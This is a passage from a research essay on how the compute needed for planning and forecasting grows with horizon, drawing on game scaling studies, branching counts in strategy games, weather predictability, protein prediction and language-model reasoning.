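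Harder tasks may require more compute without changing the rate of improvement. In Hex, a larger board shifts the whole curve towards higher compute but leaves the slope about the same. *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* (2025) reports that Hilton and colleagues found something similar in single-player games, where greater difficulty raised the compute needed but did not affect the scaling exponents. If this holds more widely, a harder problem takes more compute to start on, but each further gain still multiplies the compute needed by the same factor.

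### Why the returns might be logarithmic

Neumann and Gros (2024) looked for an explanation in how often positions occur, in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*. Every game starts from the same position, but later positions appear in fewer games as play branches. In Connect Four and Pentago, the tenth most common position appears very roughly a tenth as often as the most common one, and the hundredth a hundredth as often. If that pattern were exact, the positions ranked 11 to 100 would together occur about as often as those ranked 101 to 1,000. A network that learned positions in order of frequency would therefore have to learn ten times as many positions for each equal increase in the share of play it understood.

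The networks predicted the most common positions most accurately, even though these come early in the game and are the hardest to calculate. When Neumann and Gros changed how randomly the Connect Four players chose their moves, the frequencies of positions and the benefit of larger networks changed together. This supports a connection between the two, but Neumann and Gros don't have a complete theory linking accurate predictions to Elo ratings.

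### Larger networks that play worse

Neumann and Gros also found that in Checkers and in Oware, a game of capturing seeds, ratings rose with network size at first and then fell. The players had not reached perfect play, since Oware players trained with different settings achieved higher ratings.

The likely cause is that these games tend to converge on a limited set of endings, which appear very often in training. Larger Oware networks predicted the endings better and the openings worse, and the largest one learned the openings and then partly forgot them. The better endings were not worth the worse openings, because even a poorly guided search can handle simple endings. This explanation is still tentative, because the evidence is weaker for Checkers and removing late positions from the training data did not solve the problem in Oware.

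Reversals like this are easy to miss in curves such as Jones's because they show only the best player found at each level of compute. If a larger network plays worse, a smaller one takes its place on the curve. The logarithmic returns in these studies therefore describe what a developer can achieve after trying several designs, and enlarging a single design may give worse results.

In Craftax, Zheng and colleagues found that the larger of two networks performed better at one level of compute, worse at three times that level, and better again at ten times. In between, the programs were learning to enter a dungeon and had stopped fighting enemies outside it. Because they were replacing one skill with another, they had less use for the larger network's capacity. Such effects depend on each game's rules and rewards, so Zheng and colleagues doubt that a single scaling law covers every environment.

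## Measurements: how the number of options changes over time

RussellThor's argument requires the number of options to keep growing as a plan reaches further ahead. Researchers have counted the legal options at successive stages of several games, mostly to show how hard a new game is for computers. The number of options grows enormously during play in some games and shrinks in others.

### Games in which the options grow

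The clearest case of the number of options growing over time is Tribes, an open-source version of the mobile game The Battle of Polytopia, in which players capture cities, research technologies and fight over territory. On each turn, a player can make many moves in sequence, until no unit can act and the money has run out. In *Tribes*, Perez-Liebana, Hsu and colleagues (2020) ran 400 games of 50 turns between two programs. They counted the available moves at each point in a turn and multiplied the counts to get the number of options for the whole turn.

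In the first 25 turns, a player made an average of about 6.5 moves per turn, with about 22 options for each move. In the last 25, the averages were 13 moves and 86 options. The number of options for a whole turn rose from about $10^7$ to about $10^{23}$. In the last five turns, winning programs had about $10^{32}$ options per turn. The number of moves per turn grew linearly, but each extra move multiplies the number of options for the whole turn.

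A 50-turn game between two players has 100 player-turns. With $10^7$ options in each, there would be $10^{700}$ possible games. Perez-Liebana and colleagues put the total at $10^{1500}$, using the overall average of $10^{15}$ options per turn. The total is the same if the exponent rises steadily from 7 to 23, because it still averages 15. The number of options would then roughly double every turn, as in the fastest-growing case in the earlier table of growth patterns.

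In that pattern, looking twice as far ahead raises the number of futures to about its fourth power. Tribes fits this well. Its first 25 turns allow about $10^{350}$ sequences of play and all 50 allow $10^{1500}$, which is the first number raised to the power 4.3. If the number of options were constant, doubling the horizon would only square the total, so the number of possible futures in Tribes grows faster than exponentially.

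The count overstates the number of different results because it treats the same moves in a different order as a different option. If 13 moves don't affect one another, a player can make them in 13! (about 6 billion) orders and reach the same position every time. Removing those duplicates would cut the later count from $10^{23}$ to about $10^{13}$, and a similar correction would cut the early count from $10^7$ to about $10^4$. The number of options would then grow by a factor of about $10^9$ instead of $10^{16}$.

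For a program that looks only a few turns ahead, the growth in the number of options matters much less than the $10^{23}$ options it already has on the next turn. Five turns with $10^{23}$ options each allow $10^{115}$ sequences. If the options doubled every turn, the total would be about a thousand times larger, or $10^{118}$.

The figures also depend on who is playing. Winners had more options than losers. Both programs were weak, and a moderately good human player won all 25 games against the stronger one, so games between skilled players might have even more options.

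In the board game Diplomacy, seven players secretly write orders for all their units and then reveal them together. Anthony, Eccles and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration*, counted the legal orders in 21,831 games between people. On the first turn, 22 units have about ten possible orders each, giving $10^{22.3}$ combinations. The median over all movement turns was $10^{45.8}$, and the largest was $10^{64.3}$.

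Extra units explain only part of this increase. The board never holds more than 34 units, and 34 units with ten orders each would have $10^{34}$ combinations. The rest comes from units having more possible orders when they are near each other, because a unit can support the move of any neighbour, including another player's. The totals combine all seven players' orders. Dividing the exponents by seven gives an average player about a thousand options on the first turn and about three million on the median turn.

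Diplomacy allows at most 34 units, so the number of options cannot grow forever. Tribes must have a limit too, since each square of its map holds only one unit. Once a game reaches its limit, the compute needed for search grows no faster than exponentially with further lookahead. A 50-turn game can end before that happens, so compute can still grow faster than exponentially over the full range of lookahead that matters to the players.

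Games modelled on Civilization, in which players lead a society from its first settlers into the modern age, have the largest published range in the number of options. *CivRealm* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a player has about 20,000 options on turn five and $10^{166}$ late in the game. The second figure assumes 100 units with ten options each and 50 cities with 20 each, although the product is closer to $10^{165}$. Both figures are rough calculations, unlike those for Tribes and Diplomacy, which are counts from play. They also don't include the turn on which a player would reach 100 units, so they can't be used to work out a rate of growth.

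### Games in which the options shrink

In real-time strategy games, players command all their units at once without taking turns. Ontañón (2017), in *Combinatorial Multi-armed Bandits for Real-Time Strategy Games*, recorded 120 such games on eight small maps. Players had few options at first, but the number rose very rapidly as they built units and tended to fall towards the end as they destroyed each other's units.

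The averages in this study are misleading because a few positions dominate them. On the most complex map, the average was about $10^{17}$ options but the median was 15,330. On the four larger maps together, two-thirds of positions had fewer than 1,000 options, and about one in seven had more than a million. These figures are probably too low for the two most complex maps, where some positions had so many options that the computer failed to finish counting them.

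In Tetris Link, a board game in which players drop blocks into an upright grid, the number of options never grows. Müller-Brockhausen, Preuss and Plaat (2020), in *A New Challenge*, calculated that a player has at most 162 possible moves. In 10,000 simulated games, all 162 moves were available for the first eight to ten turns, and then the number fell steadily as the grid filled up.

The number of options also falls in card games where players compete for tricks, because each player's hand shrinks. *Valet* (Goadrich, Morenville and Piette, 2026) simulated 21 traditional card games and found the same steep decline for players leading a trick. Later players have even fewer options because they usually have to follow suit. A whist player with 13 cards can play them in at most 13! orders, or about 6 billion, whereas 13 options on every turn would give about 300 trillion sequences. The simulated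 players chose at random, which inflates the number of options in some of the other games, such as Skitgubbe, where real players would try to get rid of cards.

| Game | What one option is | Early in the game | Later in the game | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tribes | One player's whole turn | $10^7$ | $10^{23}$ | 400 games between programs |
| Diplomacy | All seven players' orders | $10^{22.3}$ | up to $10^{64.3}$ | 21,831 games between people |
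| CivRealm | One player's whole turn | $2 \times 10^4$ | $10^{166}$ | Rough estimate |
| Real-time strategy, most complex map | One player's simultaneous orders | Few | Peak of at least $10^{19}$, then a fall | 15 games between programs |
| Tetris Link | One block placement | 162 | Steady fall | 10,000 simulated games |
| Whist | One card | 13 | 1 | Rules of the game |

The number of options tends to rise in games where players build things and fall in games where they use things up. Even when the number of legal moves stays high, play may lead to fewer and fewer different situations. Checkers and Oware, for example, tend to converge on a limited set of endings. Real plans probably involve both processes. Someone who saves money for ten years can choose among more houses, but buying one rules out most of the others.

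### How programs play the growing games

A program could not compare every option in even one late turn of Tribes, so programs examine a small selection and differ mainly in how they choose it.

The first tree-searching program for Tribes simulated up to 20 moves ahead. That covers about three turns early in the game, but only one and a half later, when each turn contains more moves. Its simulations rarely reached the opponent's reply. The program lost most of its games to a simple rule-based player that did not look ahead. Hsu and Liebana later added pruning and knowledge of the game to this type of search (*MCTS Pruning in Turn-Based Strategy Games*, 2020), and it then beat both the rule-based player and the previously strongest program.

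Another approach is to choose orders one unit at a time. Ten units with five possible orders each have about 10 million combinations, but only 50 individual orders. Ontañón's program records the average result of each individual order it has tried. On some trials it builds a new combination, usually by giving each unit the order with the best average so far. On the others, it retests a complete combination that has already done well.

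This works perfectly if the value of a combination is the sum of the values of its orders. The late position in CivRealm would then require comparing about 2,000 individual orders instead of $10^{166}$ combinations. In a real-time strategy position with about $10^{23}$ combinations, Ontañón's method found better orders within 10,000 trials than six rival methods did. With about 10,000 combinations, its lead over the best rival was not statistically significant.

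The method can go wrong when the units' choices interact. Suppose two units have five orders each, one of which is to attack. If both attack, the player gains 10 points. If only one attacks, the player loses 5, and any other combination scores 0. When the other unit's order is random, attacking scores −2 on average and any other order scores −1. Judging each unit separately therefore makes attacking look like the worst choice, even though attacking together is the best plan. Ontañón's program would eventually find the joint attack, because it sometimes picks orders at random and records how complete combinations performed. With many units that all had to act together, this could take far too long.

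Diplomacy is full of such interactions, since an order to support a neighbour's move is useless if the neighbour doesn't move. Anthony and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to propose complete sets of orders, at first by imitating human players. The network chooses orders one by one, taking the earlier ones into account, so it can learn which supporting orders go with which moves.

To choose its orders for a turn, the program samples proposals for its own units and likely sets of orders for the other six players. It tests every proposal against the same sets of opposing orders and uses a second network to evaluate the resulting positions. It then plays the proposal with the best average evaluation. With 20 proposals and 10 sets of opposing orders, it would evaluate 200 positions, whether the turn had $10^{22}$ legal combinations or $10^{64}$.

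This program beat the previous best Diplomacy programs, but it searches only one turn ahead and relies on the evaluation for everything after that. It also can't play a good set of orders that the network never proposes. Opponents trained to find its weaknesses could still exploit it.

Sampling without good guidance does much worse. Müller-Brockhausen and colleagues tested a Monte Carlo tree search against a simple rule-based player in Hex. The search evaluated positions by playing random moves to the end of the game. It won up to 90% of games on boards with fewer than 49 spaces, but its win rate soon fell to zero on larger boards. Jones's trained players, by contrast, reached perfect play on boards of up to 81 spaces.

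Designers can also supply the guidance by hand. *AI and Wargaming*, a 2020 report by Goodman, Risi and Lucas for the British defence ministry, describes programs that choose among prepared tactics, such as taking cover or seeking high ground, instead of individual movements. This can speed up planning by orders of magnitude, but it makes the programs somewhat less flexible. In *Generating Diverse and Competitive Play-Styles for Strategy Games*, Perez-Liebana, Guerrero-Romero and colleagues (2021) gave a Tribes program 57 short scripts, each suggesting one action of a particular type. The program played much better, but it could find only actions that at least one script would suggest.

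### Legal options and options worth considering

RussellThor's argument is about the possibilities that a planner can't safely ignore, and the number of legal options is a poor measure of how many there are. In Diplomacy, many different sets of orders lead to the same position, for example when a unit supports a move that nobody opposes. In chess, Stockfish's effective branching factor is a small fraction of the number of legal moves.

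An option is worth considering if leaving it out would make a planner's decisions noticeably worse. To count such options, an experimenter could limit how many options a program may examine at each step and find the smallest limit that does not weaken its play. If that limit had to be higher for later steps, RussellThor would be right about that game. The counts for Tribes, Diplomacy and CivRealm are of legal options, whether or not they are worth considering, so they can't show whether RussellThor is right.

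Ontañón's experiments come somewhat closer. With 1,000 simulations, the program tried no more than about 400 different combinations, however many were legal, so a program's workload need not rise with the number of legal options. The experiments don't show how much better the program would have played if it had examined more options in the most complicated positions.

### How people limit their planning

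Psychologists study which options people consider mostly by giving volunteers small planning problems and testing which model of search best predicts their choices. *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work. People follow several branches of a problem but drop those that look unpromising. They also stop at a limited depth, and may then use habit to judge what lies beyond, much as a chess program uses its evaluation function.

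In one experiment, volunteers watched a lattice of discs scroll down a touchscreen and traced the path that would collect the largest ones. They planned several steps ahead. When the task became too demanding, they tended to plan fewer steps ahead or update their plans less often, rather than calculate less precisely.

According to a theoretical result in the review, when effort is limited and the tree is large, it is usually best to examine only a few options at each level so as to reach deep levels. Examining more options at each level is slightly better only when good outcomes are rare and the planner can examine very little. People also simplify the problem before searching, by dividing it into smaller problems or leaving out details that don't affect the plan.

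Most of these laboratory tasks offer only a few choices at each step. A harder one is a version of noughts and crosses on a 4×9 board, where players need four in a row. It has about $10^{16}$ possible unfinished positions. The model that best matches people's play searches the most promising lines first, discards weak branches, and sometimes overlooks features of the board. As players gain expertise, they plan further ahead and overlook fewer features.

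Psychologists still disagree about whether chess experts are better mainly because they search more deeply or because they recognise more patterns. An analysis of 12.5 million online games found that players, especially stronger ones, spent more time on positions where further calculation was more useful. People therefore adjust how much they search to the position. The analysis was not designed to test whether they need to consider more options at the tenth step of a plan than at the second.

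### The branching factor of language-model text

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next token, which is a word or part of a word, from a vocabulary of tens of thousands. The number of legal options never changes, but the model gives almost all of them a negligible probability. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured how many it effectively chooses among. If the model's choices have an average entropy (a standard measure of uncertainty) of $\bar{H}$ per token, the branching factor is

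$$B = e^{\bar{H}}$$

A model that chose evenly among four tokens would have a branching factor of 4. If it chose one token 90% of the time and a second token 10% of the time, its branching factor would be 1.4.

Yang and colleagues sampled 50 texts for each prompt and calculated the branching factor for every five tokens. They excluded the least likely tokens, which together made up about a tenth of the probability. In most cases, the branching factor fell as the text grew longer. Alignment training, which turns a model that continues text into an assistant that follows instructions, reduced the branching factor by a factor of two to five overall. At the start of a text, the reduction could be as large as tenfold, from 12 to 1.2.

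The branching factor fell even when the prompt was a string of random characters, so the fall does not depend on the text making sense. To investigate the cause, Yang and colleagues replaced the beginning of a model's text with random tokens, and the branching factor jumped, then fell again as the model wrote more. It also rose when they gave a model a plan and then told it that an event had made part of the plan unworkable, though it rose less in models with heavier alignment training.

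Later steps branch less than earlier ones, which is the opposite of what RussellThor expects for forecasts. The number of possible texts still grows exponentially if the branching factor levels off above 1. At a constant branching factor of 1.2, a model could continue in about 83 million effectively different ways over the next 100 tokens.

A low branching factor might mean that few continuations are good, or that the model gives low probability to other good ones. One experiment suggests that alternatives do become worse as a text goes on. Yang and colleagues took a reasoning model's answers to exam questions, kept the first part of each, and had the model write the rest again. Accuracy fell substantially when the rewriting began at the 25th token, and fell further when it began at the 200th. They conclude that anyone sampling several answers should let them diverge early.

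Tokens are also much smaller than the choices in a plan. Two texts can express the same idea in different words, and the choice between two methods of solving a problem may depend on a single word. So the branching factor of text doesn't show how many distinct approaches a model considers, or whether it would need to consider more on a longer task.

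## Historical records: computing power and results in games, weather, proteins and oil

Thompson and colleagues examined records from five fields to see whether extra compute has brought steady gains in practical work, which game experiments can't show. They matched the performance of successive systems with the computing power each used, then fitted a straight line to performance against the logarithm of compute.

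The chess record runs from 1957 to 2019, using games against people until 2006 and the World Computer Chess Championship after that. The Go ratings are inferred from the ranks of human opponents and the number of handicap stones. The weather record compares the temperature forecasts of NOAA, the US weather agency, with the capacity of its computers. The protein scores come from CASP, a contest in which teams predict the shapes of proteins and a perfect match earns 100 points. The oil record covers exploratory offshore wells drilled by BP.

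| Field | Gain from ten times the compute | Variation explained | Data points | Gain estimated from successive changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo | 88% | 31 | 93 Elo |
| Go | 246 Elo | 49% | 104 | 209 Elo |
| Three-day temperature forecast | 0.33 °F less error | 94% | 22 | 0.21 °F less error |
| Protein structure | 6.7 points | 87% | 5 | 7.5 points |
| BP's drilling success | 43 percentage points | 85% | 33 | 22 percentage points |

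The protein and oil records contain little usable data. Thompson and colleagues went through about 200 protein papers and found usable compute figures for only five programs. They had planned to study four oil companies, but two had too few data points and they did not trust the data from a third.

The BP figure is also hard to take literally. It describes drilling success after removing a decline of 14 percentage points a year, which Thompson and colleagues attribute to the easier sites running out. BP's compute grew about 200,000-fold between 1999 and 2020. At the fitted rates, that growth raised the success rate by about 230 percentage points, while the shortage of easy sites lowered it by nearly 300. A success rate can't change by more than 100 points, and a small error in either fitted trend would greatly change the other.

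### Compute, algorithms and the calendar

Thompson and colleagues report that computing power explains 49% to 94% of the variation in performance. The percentage compares two ways of guessing a system's performance: using the average of all systems, or using the fitted line. It is the share of the squared error that the line removes:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{sum of squared distances from the line}}{\text{sum of squared distances from the average}}$$

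In chess, the line explains 88% of the variance in Elo ratings, but programs typically fall about 180 points above or below it. In Go, the typical distance is about 400 points.

Anything that rose steadily over the same decades would also fit the improvement well, so a high percentage of explained variation does not show that compute caused it. The calendar year accounts for 98% of the variation in the logarithm of NOAA's computing power. The fitted gain per tenfold increase in compute is therefore little more than the yearly improvement divided by the yearly growth in compute, whatever caused the improvement. NOAA's average error for three-day forecasts fell from 5.8 °F in 1972 to 3.0 °F in 2017, or 0.062 °F a year, and its compute grew tenfold about every five and a half years. Multiplying 0.062 °F by five and a half gives about a third of a degree, the same as the fitted line.

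Algorithms improved over the same decades, and so did the satellites and other instruments that supply weather data. The line therefore includes gains that did not come from compute. In chess, the contribution of algorithms is clearly large. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that a modern program could have played at Kasparov's level on a single personal computer from 1994, while Deep Blue used 480 specialised processors. Rebel gained 36 points per doubling of compute from modern hardware, or about 120 per tenfold increase, which is half the historical figure.

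Thompson and colleagues give two reasons to think that more computing power caused the improvements. Engineers in these fields run experiments before buying larger machines, for example by giving a one-hour forecast calculation two hours to see whether the result improves. Owners have also spent hundreds of millions of dollars on computers, which would make little sense if they gained nothing. Both are evidence that compute helps, but neither shows how many of the 242 points compute alone would have added.

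The last column of the table shows a stricter test, which compares changes from one record to the next. If compute drives performance, an unusually large jump in compute should bring an unusually large improvement. The chess estimate falls to 93 points, and changes in compute explain only 3% of the variation in changes in rating. For weather forecasts four to seven days ahead, the effect is too small to distinguish from chance. This test may be too strict, since programmers need time to make full use of a new machine.

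The records are also a weak test of whether returns are logarithmic. Thompson and colleagues also fitted a power law, in which ten times the compute multiplies performance by a fixed factor. It explained 80% of the variation in chess, 63% in Go and 92% in three-day forecasts. These figures are not strictly comparable with those in the table, because they measure performance on a logarithmic scale, but neither curve is clearly better. For weather, the logarithmic fit would bring the error to zero after about nine more tenfold increases in compute, which is impossible. The power law cuts the error by about 8% with each tenfold increase, so the gains in degrees shrink.

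### Protein structure and the cost of a particular method

A protein is a chain of small units that folds into a particular shape. Thompson and colleagues quote an early estimate that a moderate-sized protein has $10^{300}$ possible configurations, far too many for any computer to check. The writer Ramez Naam argued that exponentially hard problems, such as protein folding, would keep an AI from rapidly making itself smarter. The essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* disputes this on the grounds that results about exponential difficulty usually concern exact solutions to the worst cases. In the travelling salesman problem, the task of finding the shortest route through a set of cities, the worst cases are thought to take exponential time to solve exactly. Yet programs have found a route through 1.9 million cities that is within 0.05% of the shortest possible.

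Protein prediction shows how much the cost can depend on the method. Rosetta@home, which uses thousands of volunteers' computers, produces many candidate structures for each protein. Its developers tested the effect of producing more candidates without changing the method. According to the coefficients that Thompson and colleagues report, ten times the compute added only 0.3 points out of 100 for the hardest proteins, 0.8 for those of medium difficulty and 0.6 for the easiest. (Their text gives gains of 3% to 8%, which does not match the coefficients.)

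AlphaFold, developed by DeepMind, instead trained a neural network on protein structures that laboratories had already worked out. Between 2015 and 2021, the compute used by the programs in the CASP record rose about 29,000-fold, and the top score reached 92. On the fitted line, that much extra compute corresponds to a gain of about 30 points. At Rosetta's rates, the gain would have been between one and four points.

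Most of the improvement therefore seems to have come from the new method, although AlphaFold also needed a great deal of compute. The fitted line doesn't show this break because two of its five points are versions of AlphaFold. The compute figure for one of those points is a rough estimate, and the comparison with Rosetta may extend Rosetta's trend beyond the range that project tested.

AlphaFold showed that predicting the shapes of real proteins does not require a search through all $10^{300}$ configurations, much as playing chess well does not require examining every legal move. It did not make the worst cases of protein folding easy. Naam's argument holds only if predicting real proteins' shapes is as hard as searching every configuration. Other problems may lack such a shortcut, or the decades of laboratory results needed to learn it.

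### What each further day of forecasting has cost

Unlike proteins and oil, weather has a lookahead horizon, so its record can be used to estimate how the compute needed grows with lookahead. Thompson and colleagues fitted a separate line for forecasts three, four, five, six and seven days ahead. Solving each line for an average error of 5 °F gives the compute at which that forecast reached this accuracy.

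| Days ahead | Compute needed, relative to three days | Increase over the previous day |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | |
| 4 | 33 | 33 times |
| 5 | 700 | 22 times |
| 6 | 36,000 | 51 times |
| 7 | 1.1 million | 30 times |

Each extra day took about 30 times as much compute on average, with no clear acceleration. Compute therefore grew exponentially with the number of days, as in a search with a constant effective branching factor. The individual factors are uncertain because small changes in the fitted slopes would alter them considerably. Better instruments and algorithms also contributed to the gains, and without them compute would probably have had to grow faster for the same gains.

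Conventional weather models use much of their compute on detail. They divide the atmosphere into blocks and calculate how each affects its neighbours. Halving each dimension of the blocks takes eight times the compute. The European forecasting centre ECMWF reduced its blocks from 210 kilometres across in 1979 to 9 kilometres in 2016. Forecasters also run a model from many slightly different starting points to see how far the results diverge, which can multiply the compute by another 50 to 100.

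### When errors double at a steady rate

Forecasters need those repeated runs because the atmosphere is chaotic, meaning that small differences in its starting state grow into large ones. Suppose that an error doubles every $T$ days and that a forecast becomes useless once the error reaches $L$. With a starting error of $e_0$, the horizon is

$$T \log_2 \frac{L}{e_0}$$

If forecast errors double every $T$ days, halving the starting error adds $T$ days to the forecast, however small the error already is. Extending a forecast by ten days requires a starting state about a thousand times as precise if errors double daily, and four times as precise if they double every five days.

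The compute needed to forecast further ahead depends on how much it takes to reduce the error. If halving the error takes eight times the compute and errors double daily, each extra day of forecast multiplies the compute by eight. The compute required then grows exponentially with the horizon, though any horizon can be reached in principle. In practice, more compute cannot replace missing observations.

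The limit of about two weeks on weather forecasting came from an estimate of this kind. In 1966, Charney and colleagues found a doubling time of five days in an early atmospheric model and extrapolated the limit from it, according to *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025).

### Lorenz's finite limit

The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that better measurements cannot extend the forecast horizon beyond a certain limit. In *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion* (1969), he modelled a fluid in which errors grow faster at smaller scales. An error in the position of a cloud soon affects the surrounding storm, and later the weather across a whole hemisphere. When the model used values resembling those of the atmosphere, cloud-sized motions were predictable for about an hour, ordinary weather systems for a few days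 and the largest patterns for a few weeks.

Suppose that forecasters halve the size of the smallest features they can observe correctly. They gain only the time that an error needs to spread from the new scale to the old one, and this time gets shorter as the features get smaller. Leung, Leutbecher and colleagues (2019), in *Atmospheric predictability*, give the gain from the $j$th halving as proportional to $2^{-\beta j}$. The value of $\beta$ depends on how the wind's energy is divided between large and small motions, and Lorenz found it to be 2/3 for a distribution like the atmosphere's. Each gain is then 63% of the last. If the first halving adds five days, all possible halvings together add

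$$5\,(1 + 0.63 + 0.63^2 + \dots) = \frac{5}{1 - 0.63} \approx 13.5 \text{ days}$$

In this example, five halvings add 12 days and eight add 13, but no number of halvings adds 14. If each halving takes eight times the compute, adding 12 days takes about 33,000 times the original amount and adding 13 takes about 17 million times. The compute required therefore grows faster than exponentially as the horizon approaches the limit.

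Lorenz's argument resembles RussellThor's, because a forecast for the week after next must include details that a forecast for tomorrow can ignore. Lorenz's claim is stronger, though. RussellThor expects distant forecasts to take a great deal of computation, while Lorenz's argument implies that they are impossible.

The argument depends on the energy distribution. If small motions hold much less energy, $\beta$ falls to zero in Lorenz's theory and the limit disappears, although Leung and colleagues still found a small positive $\beta$ in simulations of that borderline case. According to *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, critics also object that Lorenz used equations for a two-dimensional fluid while emphasising results for the atmosphere-like distribution. Leung and colleagues reply that the distribution matters much more than the choice of equations.

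Mathematicians have also proved that a two-dimensional fluid with friction is predictable indefinitely if the starting error is small enough. Leung and colleagues reconcile this with Lorenz's result by noting that the guarantee applies only once a model resolves the tiny scales at which friction smooths out motion, which is impossible in practice. According to *The real butterfly effect* (2014), it is still an open question whether the equations for a three-dimensional fluid imply a strict limit on predictability.

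Selz and Craig (2026), in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, used ICON, a conventional weather model, to test for a limit on how far ahead weather can be forecast. They ran it with initial errors ranging from today's typical size down to a thousandth of that. Every equal percentage reduction in error extended the forecast horizon by the same amount of time until the error was about a tenth of today's. Further reductions added less, and the horizon levelled off at 12 to 13 days by their measure of usefulness. Current forecasts are therefore still in the range where the horizon grows with the logarithm of precision. Durran and Gingrich (2014) similarly suggest that errors in large-scale patterns, rather than errors spreading up from the smallest scales, often limit regional forecasts.

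### Machine-learned forecasts

Since about 2022, neural networks trained on past weather have changed how much compute a forecast takes. Most learn from about 40 years of reconstructed weather and predict the next 6 to 24 hours in one step, then use that prediction as input to forecast further ahead. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, report that trained networks run up to 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than conventional models and have outperformed them for up to ten days ahead. The speed-up doesn't count the compute used to train the networks or to reconstruct past weather with a conventional model.

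As with proteins, an earlier estimate had made this approach look hopeless. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a calculation that forecasting from past data would require $10^{30}$ years of records. That figure was for a program that looks for a past day closely resembling today, whereas neural networks learn general patterns they can apply to new situations.

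The networks are less informative about Lorenz's limit. Selz and Craig gave several of them the same tiny starting errors as ICON. Some showed no limit, because the errors kept growing at the same slow rate however small they were. Others levelled off, but only because of rounding errors and other numerical noise. For two of the networks, the noise disappeared when Selz and Craig used a different type of processor. Chen and colleagues found that newer networks, designed to produce a range of possible forecasts, are also poor at reproducing the rapid early growth of small errors.

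Hassanzadeh and colleagues trace this to the training data, which leave out small and fast motions. A network can learn the average effect of clouds on a storm without tracking individual clouds, so it avoids their rapidly growing errors. In a simplified model of the atmosphere, networks trained on data that included the small, fast motions reproduced the rapid growth of errors, but their large-scale forecasts were about seven times less accurate. Forecasts from Pangu-Weather, a leading network, were useful for 9.3 days with 24-hour steps but only 2.0 days with one-hour steps. The Pangu-Weather comparison is harder to interpret, because taking 24 steps a day also gives the network more chances to add errors of its own.

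Vonich and Hakim challenge the two-week limit most directly. They took GraphCast, another weather network, and repeatedly adjusted its starting conditions until its forecasts matched what had happened. Across 732 starting times in 2020, this reduced the ten-day forecast error by an average of 86%. In a set of 61 cases, forecasts remained useful for 27.5 days and kept some skill for more than 30.

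This method requires knowing the later weather, so nobody can use it for a real forecast. The adjustments may also compensate for GraphCast's faults instead of correcting errors in the measurements. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting conditions to Pangu-Weather, the four-day forecast error fell by 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast. They argue that the atmosphere's large-scale patterns are probably predictable well beyond two weeks. This is possible, but a network that omits small, rapidly growing errors is a poor test of whether those errors limit how far ahead the weather can be predicted.

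### Forecasting a system and steering it

A limit on forecasting limits planning less, because a planner can often correct errors as they appear. Suppose a drone's distance from its intended path doubles every minute, and its sensors measure its position to within a metre. An uncorrected error of one metre would grow to about a kilometre in ten minutes. If the drone measures its position every minute and steers back, it stays within about two metres of the path. It needs the same amount of computation each minute, so the total grows only in proportion to the length of the flight.

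*Complexity no Bar to AI* credits the mathematician John von Neumann with the idea of predicting stable processes and controlling unstable ones. Control requires frequent measurements and actions strong enough to reverse an error before it grows too large. Nobody can control the whole atmosphere this way, but a ship's captain who can't forecast a storm three weeks ahead can still avoid it by changing course when it appears in a five-day forecast. An irreversible choice, such as where to build a harbour, has to be based on long-run weather averages instead.

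## Language models: longer thinking and longer tasks

With more compute, a chess engine can search more plies and a weather model can forecast more days. A language model uses more test-time compute mainly by producing more text, because it writes one token after another with roughly the same amount of computation for each. It can reason at length before answering, which *reasoning models* are trained to do. It can also attempt the same problem many times, or check its work, for example by running the code it has written and fixing the errors.

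A long chain of reasoning resembles tree search when the model tries one approach, finds a flaw and goes back to try another. But the model chooses which options to consider and when to drop them, without alpha-beta's guarantee that the ignored options were no better. Looking twice as far ahead in chess squares the number of positions in the tree, while a chain of reasoning twice as long takes about twice the compute. The benefit of the extra text depends on how well the model chooses what to write next, which it learns mostly in training. Better-trained Hex players similarly needed less search.

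### Longer reasoning

Longer reasoning helps most when a problem has many steps that must be done in order. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that assigned common words numbers from −99 to 99, then had them add up the numbers for lists of those words. This requires no search, because the model is given all the facts and the procedure for every step.

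Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 could not do four additions in a single answer. DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning version, did over 100. GPT-5 did over 2,100, and the next best model, Claude 4 Sonnet, did 432. A model can do only a limited amount of computation before it produces the next token, so it needs to write down running totals. Each further addition takes about one more line of reasoning, so test-time compute grows only in proportion to the length of the sum.

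On exam questions, accuracy usually rises with the logarithm of compute instead. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) plots the accuracy of 19 reasoning models against the logarithm of the compute they used per question. Accuracy rises along a roughly straight line and then flattens. On GSM8K and MATH500, two sets of easier mathematics questions, it flattens below $10^{16}$ operations per question. That is about 50,000 tokens for a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, at the usual estimate of two operations per parameter. On AIME 2025, a difficult school mathematics competition, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy flattens at much higher compute.

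These curves compare different models, so a model that used more compute may have been larger or better trained as well as reasoning for longer. They therefore show the gain from choosing a model that uses more compute, and don't isolate the effect of longer thinking. The flattening is also hard to interpret, because a model that already answers nearly every question correctly has little room to improve. The paper argues that extra compute cannot help with problems beyond a model's basic ability. That may be true, but testing it would require giving the same model increasing amounts of compute on problems it fails.

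### Repeated attempts

Repeated attempts are easier to study, because an experimenter can keep the model fixed and change only the number of attempts. Fogelson and colleagues report a formula, from work by Brown and colleagues in 2024, that often fits the share of questions a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts:

$$\text{share solved} \approx e^{-c\,k^{-\beta}}$$

Here $c$ and $\beta$ are positive numbers fitted to the results. Once the model solves most of the questions, the unsolved share is close to $c\,k^{-\beta}$. If $\beta$ is 0.5, for example, each halving of the unsolved share takes four times as many attempts.

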